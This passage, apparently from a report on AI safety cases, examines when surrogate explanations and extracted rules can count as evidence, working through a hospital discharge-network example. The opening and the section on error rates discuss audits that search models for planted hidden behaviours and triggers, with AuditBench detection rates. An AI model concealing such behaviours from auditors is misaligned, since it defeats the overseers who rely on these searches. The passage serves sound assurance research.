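The planted behaviours in AuditBench give a rough idea of how weak. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. With the best tool, the AI auditor found planted behaviours in 58% of runs. If that rate applied here and the auditor never raised a false alarm, a search that found nothing would reduce the team's estimate from 10% to

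(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

If the search detected 22.2% of such behaviours, the average success rate across tools for the group of models that was harder to audit, the estimate would fall only to 8%. The search would have to detect about 94% of them to reach the 99.3% confidence that each component needed in the safety-case fragment that Barrett and colleagues analysed. A positive finding doesn't have this problem, because the team can check it by trying to trigger the behaviour in the model itself.

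Combining methods, as Nanda recommends, could greatly reduce the chance of missing a hidden behaviour. If four searches each had a 58% chance of finding it and their failures were independent, all four would miss it only about 3% of the time. But a behaviour hidden well enough to escape one tool is probably harder for the others to find too, so the real miss rate would be higher.

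## Criteria for admitting an extracted rule or surrogate as evidence

There appears to be no accepted standard for when an extracted rule or surrogate may serve as evidence in a safety case. Under Ward and Habli's template, the team chooses the level of fidelity. Biloš and colleagues set four pass marks for rules about tabular models, but they were answering a research question, not supporting a safety claim.

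The closest thing to a standard is a set of 19 criteria for explanations, which engineers at NVIDIA derived from four publications that apply to self-driving cars (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026, *Output Type Before Quality*). They then assessed whether each of six kinds of explanation could in principle meet each criterion. One of the publications, ISO/PAS 8800, calls for a chain of cause and effect that leads from a triggering condition to an error. SHAP produces a ranked list of features, so it could not meet this criterion however much it was improved.

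An explanation of the right form can still be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues fitted a causal model, the kind of explanation that met the most criteria, to a driving system's behaviour under seven kinds of image disturbance, such as fog and brightness. All seven measurably changed the path the system planned, but the model linked only three of them to the change in the main analysis, and four under the standard, less strict statistical threshold. The rubric doesn't test whether an explanation's content is right, and it doesn't cover rule sets or decision trees. The wider literature supports nine tests to fill these gaps, though nobody seems to have tried them as a set.

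### The claim and the network it concerns

A safety team should first state its claim exactly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the model version, the tasks, the operating domain and the acceptable risk. Otherwise, the team can easily use evidence about one thing to support a claim about another.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate this with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Among the named parts of returning planes, the fuselage had the most bullet holes per square foot (1.73) and the engine the fewest (1.11), which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. A hospital could make the same mistake if it measured fidelity only on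 complete records and the sickest patients tended to have gaps in theirs.

The surrogate must also come from the version of the network that the hospital will use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect explanation describes only one trained model and, because of the Rashomon effect, may not fit a retrained one. The version also includes settings outside the weights, such as the score needed for *discharge*. If the hospital lowers that score from 0.5 to 0.4, some patients get different advice from the same weights.

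*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that safety cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system whose changes people manage, and that this assumption fits fast-changing AI systems badly. After each change, the team should at least repeat its tests. It can run the new network on the same stored records, unless the developers trained the network on them.

### Agreement where it matters

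The team needs a fidelity score for each hazard region as well as one for the whole operating domain, because the overall score may not reflect fidelity in those regions. Burger recommends keeping the average but also examining the regions that matter for the intended use. Testing five regions at once takes about 4,600 records in each, rather than the 3,000 that were enough for one, because the team has to divide its 5% risk of error among the five.

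The team should also list and examine the inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's strict approach to writing safety cases, includes a suitable procedure for handling the doubts these inputs raise. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, attach each doubt to the part of the case it concerns. That part, and every claim that depends on it, counts as unsupported while the doubt is open. If the doubt is right, the team changes the case or the system, or explicitly accepts the problem as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the doubt is wrong, the team can keep it on record with the reasons, to help later reviewers who have the same worry.

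Suppose the hospital's tree outputs *keep* for a patient and the network outputs *discharge*. If the patient's blood oxygen is 86%, the claim that the network never outputs *discharge* below 88% is false. If it is 97%, the disagreement doesn't affect that claim, but it is still evidence that the tree describes the network inaccurately.

### Reasons and rival surrogates

A claim about the network's reasons needs to be tested with an intervention. To establish when a model's statements about itself could count as evidence, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes that researchers identify an internal state without relying on those statements, then change the state while keeping the prompt fixed. A team testing a surrogate should take similar precautions. It should change only the supposed reason, and it shouldn't treat the surrogate's agreement with the network as confirmation of that reason.

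Changing one input at a time may not be enough. If the network outputs *keep* when oxygen is low or the pulse is fast, and a patient has both, correcting either one alone leaves the output at *keep*. The team must try all four combinations to see that either condition is sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions.

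The team should also check that no other surrogate of equal fidelity contradicts the one in its safety case. Some of the best evidence on how often explanations conflict comes from circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a network that produces a behaviour. Mahale (*Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026) searched a small version of GPT-2 for the circuit that picks the right name to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study planned 15,840 runnable combinations of settings, all drawn from published work. A program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

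Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 41.1% gave the most common one, which located the behaviour mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, located it in late layers. Two results picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Some of these differences concerned only the circuit's size, but when two circuits were the same size, their main layers still differed 27.1% of the time.

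Mahale proposes that such an explanation is fit to file only if nearly all defensible analyses produce the same statement, or at least 80% under the loosest version of the rule. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. The count also depends on which analyses someone includes, so the majority could be wrong.

For claims about outputs, a conflict between surrogates can show which cases to test. If one of twenty equally faithful trees discharges some patients with low oxygen, the team can run the network on those patients and see which tree is right. Claims about mechanisms can't be checked so quickly, so a conflicting explanation should stay out of the safety case until an intervention resolves the conflict. Even if all twenty trees agree, they may all be wrong about the same patients, because they learned from the same records.

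### Error rates, advance plans and readers

A search that finds no fault is good evidence only if it would probably have found one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several measures of how strongly evidence *E* supports a claim *C*. One of them, which Good and Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is

log( P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) )

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm of the ratio is 0 and the evidence neither supports nor weakens the claim.

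If a search for hidden triggers in a network finds none, the strength of that evidence is given by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding nothing if there is no trigger divided by the probability of finding nothing if there is one. The second probability is the search's miss rate, which the team can estimate by planting faults. The best tool in AuditBench missed 42% of planted faults. A search with that miss rate and no false alarms would give a ratio of only about 2.4, while a miss rate of 1% would give a ratio of 100.

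Some popular kinds of explanation are known to have high error rates. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* cites tests of raw attention weights, which people often read as showing what supported a model's answer. In those tests, 28% to 48% of the most attended features counted against the answer.

The team should choose its checks before it sees any results, and someone independent should be able to repeat them. If a team tries twenty surrogates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a check by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Mahale committed to a plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Running other people's software can also expose simple faults. One of the seven search methods in the library Mahale used crashed every time on the library's own standard task.

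The intended reader must also be able to follow the surrogate. Researchers rarely test this (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that people often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

Bloomfield proposes an "Understanding Basis", which would justify why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision, and a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which each participant would set out what they understand and which doubts remain. Reviewers might also receive a plausible but flawed output, to test whether they notice the flaw. For example, the hospital could ask doctors to review a copy of its tree with an added path that wrongly sends home patients with 85% oxygen saturation. Bloomfield describes these ideas as preliminary and has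 not yet tried them in practice.

### What each kind of claim needs

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several families of evidence, including empirical tests, formal methods and findings about mechanisms. The claim a team makes determines which of these it needs.

| Kind of claim | Evidence needed | What a surrogate can contribute |
|---|---|---|
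| Existence: the network does this at least once | One run of the deployed network on an input from the operating domain | An input to try |
| Frequency: it does this on a certain share of inputs | A new random sample from the stated population, with a confidence limit | A limit on the rate, if the team measures disagreement on the same population |
| Universal: it does this on every input in a domain | A proof that covers the whole domain, or a run on every input if there are few enough | A rule to prove |
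| Reasons: it does this because of a certain input or internal state | Interventions, including on correlated inputs together, and a check of rival explanations | A reason to test |
| Absence: a behaviour or mechanism does not exist | For a behaviour, the same as for a universal claim. For a mechanism, a proof or a design that rules it out; otherwise, searches with known miss rates give partial support | A rule to prove, or places to look |

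An existence claim requires little of the surrogate because the team can confirm the claim by running the network itself. Suppose a poor surrogate, which agrees with the network only 60% of the time, predicts that the network would discharge a certain 91-year-old. If the team runs the network on that patient's record and it outputs *discharge*, the claim is established, even if the team found the record by a lucky guess. The team does have to run the deployed version, on a record that could occur in the operating domain. If the output is partly random, as it often is with language models, one run shows that the output can occur but not how often.

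A claim of absence also covers inputs that nobody has tested. If a patient's record had 20 entries with ten possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ possible records, and a computer that checked a million per second would take about three million years to check them all. A proof can cover all of them. Without a proof, a search that finds nothing can lower the plausible failure rate but not bring it to zero. A more faithful surrogate doesn't change this unless someone proves a limit on its error for every input.

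### The discharge tree

Suppose the hospital's tree agrees with the network on 99% of patients overall, and on all of 3,000 newly drawn patients with low oxygen. Here is how its evidence might do on the nine tests:

| Test | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Named the network version, the hospital, the year and "recorded blood oxygen below 88%" | Pass |
| Deployed version | Queried the installed network at its current settings | Pass, until the next change |
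| Fidelity by region | Measured it overall and for patients with low oxygen | Pass for a frequency claim |
| Disagreements | Reviewed them all and found none with low oxygen | Pass |
| Interventions | None | Fail: no claims about reasons |
| Rival surrogates | Grew 20 trees and ran the network where they differed on low oxygen; it kept every patient | Pass |
| Known error rates | Planted no faults | Fail: no claims based on the method's failure to find a fault |
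| Advance plan and repetition | Wrote the plan before drawing the sample; an outside team repeated the checks | Pass |
| Intended reader | Doctors spotted a wrong path in a copy of the tree | Pass |

The two failures don't affect a claim about frequency, because that claim depends on the 3,000 runs. The safety case can therefore include this:

> In 2027, version 4.2 of the network will advise discharge for at most 0.1% of this hospital's patients with recorded blood oxygen below 88%. We have 95% confidence in this limit, provided that these patients resemble the 3,000 we sampled in 2026.

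It can't include this:

> The network never advises discharge when blood oxygen is below 88%, because the tree never does and it agrees with the network on 99% of patients.

The word "never" needs a proof, and the 99% provides no information about patients with low oxygen. If a verifier proved the rule for every record within stated limits, the team could keep "never" and cite the proof in place of everything after the comma.

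Several defeaters remain even for the admissible claim:

- The sample may be smaller than it looks. The network runs every morning, so 3,000 records could come from 600 patients with five mornings each. If patients' results hardly change from day to day, the sample is worth about 600 records, and the limit rises to 0.5%. Drawing one morning per patient would remove this doubt.
- Next year's patients may differ from this year's, for example after an outbreak of a new illness. The team can monitor admissions and draw a new sample if they change.
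- The oxygen reading may be wrong or missing. The claim doesn't cover a patient whose record has no reading, so the team has to test such records separately.
- The threshold of 88% may be too low. Doctors have to settle this, because no test of the tree or the network can.

### Whether a simple explanation can be faithful enough

Some researchers argue that regulators' demands are impossible to meet. Rao presents a theorem that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. *The Explainability Trilemma* summarises the choice as any two of power, simplicity and fidelity.

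It is less clear how much fidelity a simple explanation has to lose. Rao incorrectly states that for a random yes-or-no function, nearly any explanation shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. An explanation that lists three quarters of the answers and gives "yes" for the rest is about a quarter shorter than the table but wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. The printed proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

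Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result. In a complex environment, an AI can't perform well and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough to understand. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of the explanation ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

*Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the AI gives to output *y* for input *x*, and *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. A completely faithful explanation is defined as one that lets a computer recalculate *Q*. The computer can then produce *y* from *x*, the explanation, and a code that picks out *y*, which is shorter when *y* is more probable. Together, the explanation and the code can't be much shorter than *C*(*y* | *x*). So if *C* is large for the right outputs and the AI gives them high probability,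 the explanation must be long.

The inequality places no useful limit on explanations of the hospital's network. The network outputs only *keep* or *discharge*, and a program that prints one of two words is very short, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is always small. The inequality matters more for systems that produce long texts or images. Suzuki and Wang also consider only complete faithfulness and leave partial faithfulness to future work. They conclude that explanations should cover the behaviour that matters for the application, and that governance should be based on the assumption that explanations are incomplete.

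*The Explainability Trilemma* points out that the disagreements in Rao's theorem may all fall on inputs that never occur in use. This helps only while the system receives the same kinds of input, because a new group of patients or a deliberate attack could produce inputs where the disagreements occur. The safety case should therefore state its assumptions about the inputs and how the team will monitor them.

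A safety claim also usually concerns one property, not the whole function. If a network keeps every patient with oxygen below 88% and follows no pattern for everyone else, no short explanation could reproduce its outputs, but the one-line rule about low oxygen would be exactly true.

Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin to argue that a model can be "true enough" for its purpose, and that leaving out detail can improve understanding. A tree that is wrong about 1% of patients may be true enough to show a new doctor how the network usually behaves, but it isn't true enough to support a claim about the 0.8% of patients with low oxygen.

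In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby want every conclusion to follow deductively from stated premises, because a step that only makes a conclusion likely may hide a safety flaw. An argument from a surrogate can meet this standard if it states the premise linking the surrogate to the network and includes the uncertainty in the claim, as "at most 0.1%" does. But Bloomfield and Rushby also say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. They were writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight control, and discuss AI elsewhere.

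### Testing instead of explaining

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should rely less on explanation and more on validation, which checks that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. A misleading explanation can make people trust a bad system. Validation measures results, so it works even for systems that nobody can explain. The discharge example supports their view, since the admissible claim comes from running the network on 3,000 patients and does not depend on the tree.

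Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby note that catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate with one aircraft. Regulators can certify aircraft sooner because engineers have other reasons to trust the design. Without such reasons, *n* hours without failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* failure-free hours. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same *n* hours make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely.

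The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. It would need about 3 million patients with low oxygen to show by testing that the network discharges at most one in a million of them. At 800 such patients a year, this would take about 3,700 years.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel say that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of evidence suggests when to switch from validation to explanation. After a system has passed many tests, another pass is expected and adds little, so a different kind of evidence is worth more. Another 3,000 patients without a failure would lower the hospital's limit from 0.1% to 0.05%, while a proof of the 88% rule would lower it to zero for every record the proof covers.
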